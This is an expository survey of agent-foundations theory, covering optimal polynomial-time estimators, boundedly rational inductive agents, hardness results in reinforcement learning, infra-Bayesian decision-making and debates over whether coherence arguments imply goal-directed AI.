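Logical induction assigns probabilities to single sentences, including some that no computation will ever settle. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) instead considers large families of questions with definite answers. Suppose a car passes with the number 7614829 on its licence plate, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 odds that the number isn't prime. You should accept if the probability that it is prime is above 1/11, or about 9%. You can't factor the number in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 6.3% of numbers near this size are prime, and excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 raises this to about 24% (6.3% × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4). Kosoy rounds more roughly and gets 22%. Either way you should accept the bet, even though you would lose it, since the number is 271 × 28,099.

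In the formal version, there is a probability distribution over questions *x* of each size *k*, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time estimator P is *optimal* if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

$$E\big[(P-f)^2\big] \le E\big[(Q-f)^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where ε(*k*) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/*k*, 1/*k*² and every other fixed power. Squared error is a suitable measure because an agent expects the lowest squared error when it reports its actual probability.

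Equivalently, the estimator's errors must be nearly uncorrelated with the output of every polynomial-time test S, meaning that the average of (P − *f*)S must be close to zero. Suppose an estimator gives 24% for every number that passes the three divisibility tests. Let S be 1 for multiples of 7 and 0 otherwise. About one number in seven is a multiple of 7, and no multiple of 7 near this size is prime, so the average of (P − *f*)S is 0.24/7, or 0.034. Another estimator that gives 0% for multiples of 7 and otherwise matches the first has an expected squared error lower by 0.24²/7, or 0.008.

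To see why the two conditions are equivalent, let *c* be the average of (P − *f*)S for a test with values between −1 and 1. Changing the estimate to P − *c*S lowers the expected squared error by at least 2*c*² − *c*² = *c*². If no rival can improve on P by more than ε, then *c* can't be larger than √ε. In the other direction, for any rival Q,

$$E\big[(P-f)^2\big] - E\big[(Q-f)^2\big] = 2E\big[(P-f)(P-Q)\big] - E\big[(P-Q)^2\big].$$

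The difference P − Q is itself a feasible test, so if no test has an average above ε, no rival beats P by more than 2ε. The square root matters for ordinary numbers, since an ε of 0.0001 in the squared-error condition guarantees only 0.01 in the test condition, but the square root of a negligible error is still negligible. In Kosoy's version of the proof, programs also receive a short advice string for each size, which can contain numbers such as *c*.

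Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. They can be added for mutually exclusive answers, and under some conditions they are well calibrated. They can also be uninformative. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, the best feasible estimate for some questions with definite answers is always ½.

Proving that an estimator is optimal would normally mean proving that no feasible program does better, which is usually very hard. Kosoy avoids this difficulty for problems where a program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, the question might be whether the smaller prime factor of a large number ends in 3, where the number is the product of two primes. Finding the primes from the number may be infeasible, but a program can pick the two primes first, multiply them to produce the question, and get the answer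 from the smaller prime's last digit.

Kosoy's estimator generates many such questions, runs every short program on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the lowest squared error. With programs of up to 20 bits, it compares about 2 million programs on 20⁴ = 160,000 questions. The length limit can grow slowly enough to keep the total time polynomial. Kosoy proves that this estimator is optimal, but under a specially designed definition of a small error instead of the "negligible" one above.

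### Testing what each hypothesis promises

An agent also has to turn beliefs into choices. Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximising expected utility using a logical inductor's prices fails, because the agent needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. If the agent never takes an option, bets on the result of taking it never pay out. Prices that make the option look terrible can then last forever, since no trader can profit by correcting them.

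Oesterheld and colleagues therefore set a standard for choices directly. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis whenever the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

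- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage*: for each hypothesis, the agent either rejects it only finitely many times or has good evidence against it. The evidence comes from a *test set*, which is a set of rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's *record* is the total reward in those rounds minus the total it promised. If the rejections never end, the record must fall without limit.

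Suppose the agent chooses in each round *t* between the 2*ᵗ*-th binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a sure payment *x*, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Always choosing the digit earns about 0.5 on average, and so does always taking the payment. The best feasible policy is to choose the digit when *x* is 0.3 and the payment when *x* is 0.7, which earns about 0.6 on average.

The first condition alone doesn't lead to this policy, since an agent that always chooses the digit and estimates 0.5 satisfies it. Coverage rules that agent out:

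1. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises *x*. It always keeps its promise, so its record is 0 on any test set. The agent can reject it only finitely many times, so from some round on its estimate is at least *x*.
2. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the rounds in which it tests this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. These rejections must end too, so the estimate is eventually at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
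3. In the limit, the estimate is therefore at least the larger of ½ and *x*. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of max(½, *x*), which is 0.6 here.

If the digits are unpredictable, the agent can earn this much only by choosing the digit when *x* is below ½ and the payment when *x* is above ½, except in a vanishing share of rounds. Likewise, if the agent must repeatedly choose between a digit and a sure 0.6, it learns to take the 0.6.

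### The offer that pays only if the agent refuses it

The same reasoning applies when an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of ½ and an option that gives 1 only if the agent's program takes the ½. This second option therefore gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it. The hypothesis "take the ½ and expect ½" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent's estimate is eventually at least ½ and its average reward must approach ½. The share of rounds in which it chooses the second option therefore approaches zero.

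The agent must still choose the other option now and then. Some hypothesis recommends that option and promises a reward of 1, so the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis or stop rejecting it. If it tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 tests in the first million rounds. These tests reduce its total reward by 10 units and lower the hypothesis's record to −20.

The agent would look much worse if it were judged by its regret. Whenever it takes the ½, the other option is worth 1, so its regret is ½ per round. An agent that always chose the other option would have the same regret, because it would get 0 instead of the sure ½. Tossing a coin that nobody can predict solves the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

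Oesterheld and colleagues also show that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability *p*, A pays 0.25 + *p*/2, and B always pays *p*/4 more than A. If the agent always chooses A, it gets 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because B would have paid 1. If it always chooses B, it gets 0.25 but has no regret. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, on which decision theorists disagree. An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions and doesn't randomise learns to choose A.

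### Guarantees, and two such agents in a game

More generally, if in each round the agent can quickly identify an option whose reward is at least some known amount L, then in the long run the agent's average reward will be at least the average of L. Gustafsson's job candidate would therefore eventually stop paying the dean's fee if keeping the professorship for free were always possible. If the option's rewards are random, or too hard to predict, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least their expected value.

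Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising more than it delivers runs out of money. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so each one eventually gets another chance.

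This agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. Except in trivial cases, no agent can work with only the same amount. If one did, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and could never test it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a *folk theorem*, the usual name for results that many different outcomes of a game can be stable. Two agents that meet the conditions can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0, they can learn to cooperate. (The theory needs payoffs between 0 and 1, but rescaling them changes nothing.)

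In the proof, the agents coordinate their tests. Suppose both usually cooperate and estimate a payoff of 1.5. A hypothesis that recommends defecting may promise 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. But the agent tests this hypothesis only in rounds when the other player also defects, so the hypothesis earns 0 and its record falls.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but doesn't predict it. By the same argument, one player could always cooperate while the other defects 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 0.2 and 2.6 respectively. The outcome depends on how the two agents arrange their tests, which the two conditions barely constrain.

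### How soon the guarantees apply

| | Logical inductors | Optimal estimators | Boundedly rational inductive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the theory judges | Beliefs about sentences | Estimates for random questions of a given size | Choices and estimates of their reward |
| What the agent must withstand | Polynomial-time traders with limited losses | Polynomial-time rival estimators | Hypotheses within a time limit |
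| Guarantee | No trader gains without limit | No rival has a noticeably lower expected squared error | Average reward at least matches what reliable hypotheses promise |
| When it applies | In the limit, with no computable timetable | For large enough questions | In the limit |

Only Kosoy's standard sets how fast the remaining error must shrink, and even there the size at which this rate starts to apply can differ for every rival. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors that randomise. They leave open whether a modified version of their conditions would also make beliefs coherent.

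In the auction, the speed of learning can depend greatly on details that the theory leaves open. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, hypothesis number *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*i*²*n*) in round *n*. If others always bid 0.5, the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid them, however good its advice is. An allowance of 1/(*i*²√*n*) also meets the theory's requirements and reduces the wait to fewer than 700 rounds. But larger allowances also let unreliable hypotheses bid more, so after 10,000 rounds the average overestimate could be as high as 0.03, compared with 0.002 under the first scheme.

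By design, the theory covers only the reward in the current round, so faster learning wouldn't help with decisions that affect later decisions. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6 but leaves no reward available in the next round, while option B gives 0.5 and has no later effects. The agent learns to choose A and averages 0.3 per round, although always choosing B would give it 0.5. One could treat a week-long plan as a single option, but then each test of a hypothesis would take a week.

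## When data and computation are limited together, from 2018

An agent short of both experience and computing power can do far worse than an agent short of only one. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* for a class of MDPs in which an agent with enough of either can do well.

### Few samples but no fast algorithm

In these MDPs, a short formula gives the value of every state. Each state *s* has *d* known numbers ψ₁(*s*), …, ψ*d*(*s*), called features, and the best achievable reward from that state is a weighted sum of them:

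$$V^*(s) = \theta_1\psi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_d\psi_d(s).$$

The same weights, applied to the features of the pair (*s*, *a*), also give Q\*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The agent knows the features but not the weights. A delivery robot's features might be its battery charge and the number of parcels it carries.

The other assumptions make the problem easier:

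- An action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and only the rewards are random.
- There are only two or three actions, and an episode lasts at most a number of steps proportional to *d*.
- The agent can look up the features, next state and a random reward for any state and action, wherever it is.
- It only has to find a policy within ¼ of the best, in a problem where the best value is at most 1.

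An agent that knew the weights could calculate Q\* for each action with only *d* multiplications and take the best one. Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent with unlimited computing power could learn a good policy from a number of samples polynomial in *d*, however many states there are. But Kane and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find such a policy with 90% probability in time polynomial in *d*. RP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm usually outputs "yes" when the answer is "yes" and never does when the answer is "no". Researchers generally think RP excludes the hardest problems in NP.

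### A logic puzzle inside an MDP

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1985 that no fast randomised algorithm can solve all such puzzles unless NP = RP, even if each puzzle has at most one solution.

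Each state of the MDP is a setting of all the variables. If the setting violates a clause, the agent has three actions, each flipping one of that clause's variables. Reaching the solution gives a large reward. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are all false, which violates "*a* or *b* or *c*", and the solution has *a* and *b* true and *c* false. Flipping *a* or *b* brings the agent one step closer to the solution, and flipping *c* takes it one step further away. At least one of the three actions always helps, because the solution satisfies the clause and so must differ from the current setting in at least one of the clause's variables.

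If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the distance to the solution in this example is (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) + *c* = 2 − *a* − *b* + *c*. This is a weighted sum of known features, and only someone who knows the solution knows the weights. The rewards make the value of a state a low-degree polynomial in this distance, and so a weighted sum of products of a few variables. With 100 variables and degree 2, there are 5,051 such products, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ states.

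An agent with unlimited computing power would need few observations here. It could work out a setting that satisfies every clause it has seen and look up that state. Either the state is the solution, or the state's actions reveal a new clause. With 400 clauses, the agent would look up at most 401 states. But it would have to solve another puzzle to work out each setting.

If a fast learner existed, anyone could use it to solve these puzzles. They could calculate the features and next states from the clauses alone. They couldn't calculate the chance of a reward when the agent runs out of time, because that depends on the distance to the unknown solution. But the chance is so small that a fast learner would almost certainly get only zero rewards there, so they could always give it zero. They could then follow the policy it learned to reach the solution.

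### How much structure is enough

Kane, Lovett and colleagues strengthened the result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023). They assume that solving puzzles with *v* variables takes time 2ᶜᵛ for some positive constant *c*, even for randomised algorithms. The learner's time must then grow exponentially in at least about the fourth root of *d* or of the number of steps H, whichever is smaller. But if the rewards aren't random, an algorithm can solve the problem in time of order *d*H. Each exact reward can give the agent an equation for the weights, whereas a reward that is nearly always zero gives it almost no information.

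These results assume that the value formula holds for the best policy. Fast algorithms exist if the formula holds for every policy, with different weights for each, and the agent has a simulator. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) study the case where the formula holds for every policy in a chosen set and the agent only has to match the best policy in that set.

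They consider two such sets. In both, a policy gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of a second list of known features. A *greedy* policy takes the action with the highest score. A *softmax* policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, so it chooses between actions with scores of 1 and 0 with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Learning is intractable for both sets:

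| Policies whose values are linear in known features | Further assumptions | Time to find a nearly best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | Fixed next states and rewards | Order *d*H |
| The best one | Fixed next states, random rewards, two or three actions | Not polynomial unless NP = RP |
| All greedy ones | Simulator, margin of at most 0.05 | Not polynomial unless P = NP |
| All softmax ones | Simulator, small enough margin | Exponential in about the cube root of *d*, under the 2023 assumption |
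| All policies | Simulator | Polynomial |

The hard MDPs also show a problem with splitting an agent's shortfall into a part due to limited computation and a part due to limited experience. The best program for the agent's machine already contains the puzzle's solution and runs quickly, so the split attributes the whole loss to limited experience. But the agent may already have seen every clause, in which case more data would not help, because it lacks the computing power to learn from the data it has.

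All the hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out fast algorithms for warehouses or board games. They also describe only how the time grows. If *d* and H are both 10,000, the fourth root of each is 10, and *e*¹⁰ is only about 22,000. Other assumptions, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best, can make fast learning possible.

In an interview with Petillo, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy describes similar theorems about neural networks. Training a network can be infeasible even if some setting of its weights would fit the data perfectly. Yet networks learn well from text, sound and images, so real data presumably have some general property that makes them learnable. Kosoy speculates that this property may be compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts and of processes on different scales of space and time.

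### A prior that is simple, rich and feasible

Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic programme in 2018. One of its aims is to find a prior that meets three demands:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
- Its hypotheses are rich enough to describe the real world.
- For each hypothesis, a program can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis and the agent's history.

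AIXI's prior meets the first two demands but not the third. Limiting the running time of its programs typically makes the agent computable but not tractable. Priors over MDPs with few states and no traps meet the third demand, but they can't describe a complicated world and usually don't favour simple hypotheses. Nobody has proved that the three demands conflict.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to replace AIXI's programs with a less powerful language for building large models from small ones. One candidate, *compositional polytope-MDPs*, can place separate processes side by side and nest faster processes inside slower ones. Ten separate machines with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states, but the length of their description grows only with the number of machines. A program can find the best policy for any model in this language in time polynomial in the length of the model's description.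 This result covers planning with a known model, and the agenda lists learning an unknown one as future work.

Another candidate, *string machines*, builds automata from diagrams of boxes and wires. It can describe MDPs, and one version can describe any program, so the difficulty is restricting it enough to make planning feasible. Since 2023, Ali Cataltepe has worked out a way to account for running time in string machines, and Kosoy's students have drafted a paper on polytope-MDPs. In a later comment on the agenda, Kosoy still called the search for such a language "very much open".

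There has been more progress on predicting deterministic sequences that the agent can't influence. In *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), Kosoy measures a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest *straight-line program*, a list of rules that join pieces into longer pieces. For example, about 40 rules produce the first million symbols of the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of itself with 0s and 1s swapped (01, 0110, 01101001 and so on).

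With unlimited computation, an agent could list all sequences of low complexity that fit the data so far and predict the symbol that comes next in most of them. Every mistake would rule out at least half of the list, so the agent would make few mistakes, but the list is far too long to write out. Kosoy's algorithm runs in polynomial time and makes at most order *m* log *n* mistakes on a sequence of length *n* and complexity *m*. For the Thue–Morse sequence, this bound is about 40 × 20 = 800 mistakes in a million symbols, up to a constant factor.

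*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses a more expressive measure, the number of equations needed to determine a sequence. Each equation either gives one symbol or states that two evenly spaced series of symbols are equal. If *t*ₙ is the symbol at position *n*, counting from 0, five equations determine the whole Thue–Morse sequence:

$$t_0 = 0,\quad t_1 = 1,\quad t_{2n} = t_n,\quad t_{4n+1} = t_{2n+1},\quad t_{4n+3} = t_n.$$

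The algorithm again makes on the order of *m* log *n* mistakes, but Kosoy found no useful limit on how much memory it needs. In *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026), Kosoy restricts the descriptions again and gets an algorithm that needs very little memory and time on highly structured sequences. It is still an open problem whether more efficient prediction always requires a less expressive language.

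### Worlds the agent can't describe

A prior with only feasible hypotheses will usually leave out the true environment. An agent normally has to simulate a hypothesis to plan with it, and it can't simulate a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation finishes.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the *grain of truth problem*. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If both players use such strategies, each has ruled out the strategy the other is using. Agents with a reflective oracle, such as reflective AIXI, avoid this problem, but *The Learning-Theoretic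 Agenda* objects that they must all use the same oracle, as though someone had coordinated their designs.

If all of an agent's hypotheses are false, Bayes' rule can still make it very confident in one of them. Suppose an agent considers only two kinds of coin, which land heads 30% or 70% of the time, and initially thinks them equally likely. If it sees 60 heads in 100 flips, it favours the 70% coin by (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1. If the coin then starts to land mostly tails, the agent needs to see 20 more tails than heads before it again considers the two equally likely.

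### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents in this position. Its hypotheses may describe only part of what happens. For each action *x*, a hypothesis *h* allows a *credal set*, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the set, and takes the action for which this is highest:

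$$v_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} E_P[r], \qquad V_h = \max_x v_h(x).$$

Suppose a safe machine always pays 0.5, and a risky one pays either 1 or 0. The agent has two hypotheses about the risky machine. Under either hypothesis, the chance of a payout can change from round to round within a fixed range, even in response to the agent's actions.

| | Chance that the risky machine pays | Its worst-case value | Best choice | V*ₕ* |
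|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | Risky | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | Safe | 0.5 |

Regret after T rounds is T times V*ₕ* for the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. The agent can keep regret low without learning which hypothesis is true. For example, if the risky machine pays 70% of the time, both hypotheses will always fit the data, but an agent that keeps playing that machine earns more than either hypothesis guarantees.

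One simple rule is to play the risky machine until the total reward after *t* rounds falls below 0.6*t* − 2√*t*, and then switch permanently to the safe machine. If hypothesis 1 is true, the agent switches only if it is very unlucky, because 2√*t* is about four standard deviations. If hypothesis 2 is true, the agent falls at most about 2√*t* − 0.1*t* behind an agent that always played the safe machine, which is never more than 10, however the risky machine's payouts change.

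In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to combine hypotheses. The risky machine is worth 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other. If the agent considers both equally likely, the machine is worth ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4 for a single round. If the agent has no basis for assigning them probabilities, it uses the worst case, and the machine is worth only 0.2.

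The guarantee can be weak. Under hypothesis 2, the agent avoids the risky machine even if it would have paid out 80% of the time, and a hypothesis that rules nothing out provides no guarantee. Kosoy has conjectured that simple axioms uniquely determine the worst-case rule, but hasn't proved it.

Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent draws a ball and wins a prize if it is yellow or matches the agent's choice of red or black. In the worst case, choosing red wins with probability ⅓ and choosing black with ⅔, so the agent plans to choose black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, black now wins with probability 0 in the worst case and red with ⅓, so it switches to red.

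The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by adding the value of the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. If yellow had probability *y*, red now counts as ⅓ + *y* and black as (⅔ − *y*) + *y* = ⅔. In the worst case *y* is 0, so the agent still prefers black. This will seem strange to someone who thinks that only the colours that are still possible should matter, but the agent must do this to carry out its original plan.

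### Regret bounds and a first fast learner

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that an agent can keep its regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of such problems in which choices don't affect later rounds. The paper left open how to compute the agent's choices efficiently and how to extend the result to reinforcement learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops a more general theory of regret with credal sets.

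Kosoy and Pathak then found a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the agent's choice to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might fix the total yield of two flower beds for each amount of water, but not how the yield divides between them. The choices and outcomes must lie in balls, the reward must be linear, and the set of solutions to the equations must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

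In a simpler version of the algorithm, the agent keeps a region of outcomes it considers possible, which is very small at first. It makes the same choice for *n* rounds and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside it. It then picks the choice with the highest worst-case reward over the region. If the region contains no outcome for some choice, it tries that choice instead. The agent never learns about outcomes that don't occur, but it doesn't need to. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of this version over a million rounds with *n* = 10,000 is of order 20,000, and the full version reduces this to order 1,000.

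Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient only if its regret grows more slowly than T raised to some fixed power below 1. Under a weaker requirement, a slow algorithm could qualify by postponing its calculations until enough rounds had passed for their running time to be polynomial in T. They also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent, again for decisions that don't affect later ones. In simulations where some probabilities were unknown, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. The test problems were very small, and the comparison used the criterion that the agent was designed to optimise.

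### Planning when mistakes are permanent

If some mistakes are permanent, an agent may be unable to plan even when its hypotheses include the truth. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy in that case is NP-hard, even if the agent has only a few hypotheses, each a deterministic MDP with few states.

To see why, suppose an agent must set 100 switches in order. Under each hypothesis, a door to permanent reward opens as soon as the agent makes any one of three settings, such as "switch 4 up", "switch 17 down" or "switch 60 up". If the door is still closed after the last switch, the agent never gets any reward. Each hypothesis needs only 102 states, one for each switch and two for the endings.

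Nothing happens until a door opens, so the agent's policy is a list of 100 settings. If it has 400 equally likely hypotheses, its chance of success is the fraction of them that its list satisfies. Finding the best list is the same as satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, which is NP-hard. If the agent could start again, the problem would be trivial, because it could set every switch up and, if that failed, set every switch down.

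Setting each switch by a coin toss succeeds with probability ⅞ on average, so useful approximations may be feasible even where computing the best policy isn't. The agenda leaves open how good such approximations can be in general, and whether Bayes-optimal planning is harder than the NP-hardness result shows.

It also proposes *metacognitive agents*, which can act in the world and also run programs of their choice and observe the outputs. Such an agent learns about computations the same way it learns about anything else. Running a program rarely causes permanent harm, so the agent can experiment freely with programs and use the results to plan actions it can't undo. For example, it could test many lists of settings before touching a switch. The agent might discover a method that works well on the problems it faces, though the worst case is still hard because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists.

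Logical inductors also learn about computations, but from a fixed stream of theorems, and their guarantees concern beliefs instead of rewards. A metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run and could use what it learns to improve its learning. Existing algorithms that identify an unknown automaton from a polynomial number of queries are one possible starting point. They can run the automaton on any input, and they receive a counterexample whenever they propose the wrong automaton. An agent that predicts the outputs of programs gets such counterexamples from its own mistakes.

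Kosoy has not yet published a full analysis of metacognitive agents. Such an analysis would need to allow for programs that do cause harm, such as by exploiting a flaw in the agent's hardware. The agent also can't have a complete and correct hypothesis about all computations, because no program can compute all the facts about what programs do. So its beliefs about computations are nonrealizable even if its model of the outside world is exact.

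## Whether coherence in some situations spreads to all, from 2018

An agent with limited data and computing power will usually be consistent about some decisions and not others. For example, a person might pay a cleaner to save an hour, then work an extra hour for less than the cleaner cost. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such an agent tends to become coherent in all situations as it becomes more capable. They care because a system that pursues one goal in every situation seems more dangerous than one that plans well only within its tasks.

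### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in December 2018 that every agent is coherent by the loosest standard. A utility function can assign 1 to every complete history in which the agent always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to all other histories. The agent then maximises utility whatever it does. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which might want exactly that series of twitches. People have preferences over histories too. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, as in a money pump, but they wanted the trip.

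Shah concluded that expected utility theory alone can't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because any behaviour is consistent with the theory. Calling an agent coherent is informative only if we first specify what its utility function may depend on.

### Utility over final states only

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider a narrow class of MDPs, in which every action has one certain result and utility depends only on the final state. If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal. They prove that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case.

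Suppose a delivery robot ends its day at depot A, B or C. With an hour left, it can stay where it is or drive to either of the others.

| Depot with an hour left | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drives to B | Stays | Stays |
| B | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| C | Drives to B | Drives to B | Stays |
| Policy is optimal only if | B is at least as good as A and C | A and B are equally good, and C is no better | All three are equally good |

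Policy 2 stays at A when B is available and stays at B when A is available, so neither depot can be better than the other. Policy 3 has this kind of conflict between every pair of depots, so it can't be pursuing any particular final depot.

Earlier choices matter too, because the value of an earlier state is the highest utility the robot can still reach from it. Suppose the robot may be at the harbour or the station with two hours left, and each has one road leading only to A and another only to C. If the robot takes the road to A from the harbour but the road to C from the station, A and C must be equally good. If it otherwise follows Policy 2, all three depots must then be equally good.

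In general, a policy is optimal only in the trivial case exactly when a chain of such conflicts connects all the final states. Otherwise, we can put connected states into groups, number the groups in the order the agent's choices rank them, and use those numbers as utilities. If the policy is only within ε of optimal, a conflict between two states still means that their utilities differ by at most ε.

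Nobody trades with the robot in this proof, so it doesn't matter that real agents rarely meet a clever bookmaker. But the proof includes no uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell note that it fails if the agent can't see the full state. A commenter objects that it assumes most of what the usual theorems prove, since those start from preferences and derive a utility function.

The theorem also depends on how finely we describe the final state. If the robot keeps a log of its route and we count the log as part of the final state, "at A, having come from the harbour" and "at A, having come from the station" are different outcomes. The robot then never chooses between the same two outcomes from different starting points, so no conflict can arise and every policy passes. Rewards along the way have the same effect, because for every policy, some set of rewards makes it optimal. Wentworth and Lorell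 compare this to electric fields. For any field, there is an arrangement of charges that produces it, but the possible fields in a region without charges are much more limited. In their view, coherence likewise limits what an agent can do only when the things it cares about are far away, for instance in the distant future.

### Checking stored values locally

An agent that plans far ahead usually stores estimates of how valuable each state is, to avoid recalculating them. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), Wentworth compares these estimates to a computer's cache, a store of earlier results. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it, so if a cache of the sequence contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can tell that something is wrong without looking at any other entry.

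Wentworth's example for agents is a game with a whole number between 0 and 99. Each turn, the player does one of four things: double the number if it is a multiple of 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. A move that would leave the range does nothing. Only the final number earns points. The stored value of a number must equal the highest stored value among the numbers the player can reach from it in one turn:

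$$V(n,t) = \max_{n' \text{ reachable from } n} V(n',t+1).$$

This is a Bellman equation, the standard consistency condition for values in an MDP. The equation uses the scoring rule only on the last turn, so an observer can find a violation without knowing what the player wants. If any value violates the equation, the stored values don't fit any utility function over final numbers.

Suppose the score is the final number itself, and the player has 40 with two turns left. The next number can be 80, 42, 39 or 20, and with one turn left these are worth 82, 44, 41 and 40, so the player should double. Suppose an error changes the stored value of 20 from 40 to 95. The player then halves 40 to get 20, and ends with 40 points instead of 82. A player who never gets near 20 plays as well as before. An agent can therefore be coherent in one region and incoherent in another, and lose only when its path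 enters the incoherent region.

The values within a region can pass every check against each other and still be wrong. If the player recalculates the value of 40 from the faulty entry, it also becomes 95, and the two entries now agree. Only a check between 20 and the final scores exposes the mistake. A bonus of 55 points for holding 20 at that moment would remove even this violation, which is the triviality objection again. Wentworth shows that for any stored values, some set of rewards along the way can justify them.

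Real agents often care about both the outcome and how they reach it. A commenter gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act honourably throughout. If we judge Bob only by his final bank balance, he may look incoherent even though he isn't confused.

### Options the agent doesn't rank

An agent can also be coherent about some pairs of options and have no preference about others. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes this lack of preference from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Such preferences violate the completeness axiom, so no single utility function represents them.

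A set of utility functions can. The agent prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks it higher. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine ordering a pizza together, with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. Treating "no preference" as "equally good" would make all three toppings equally good, which contradicts their preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

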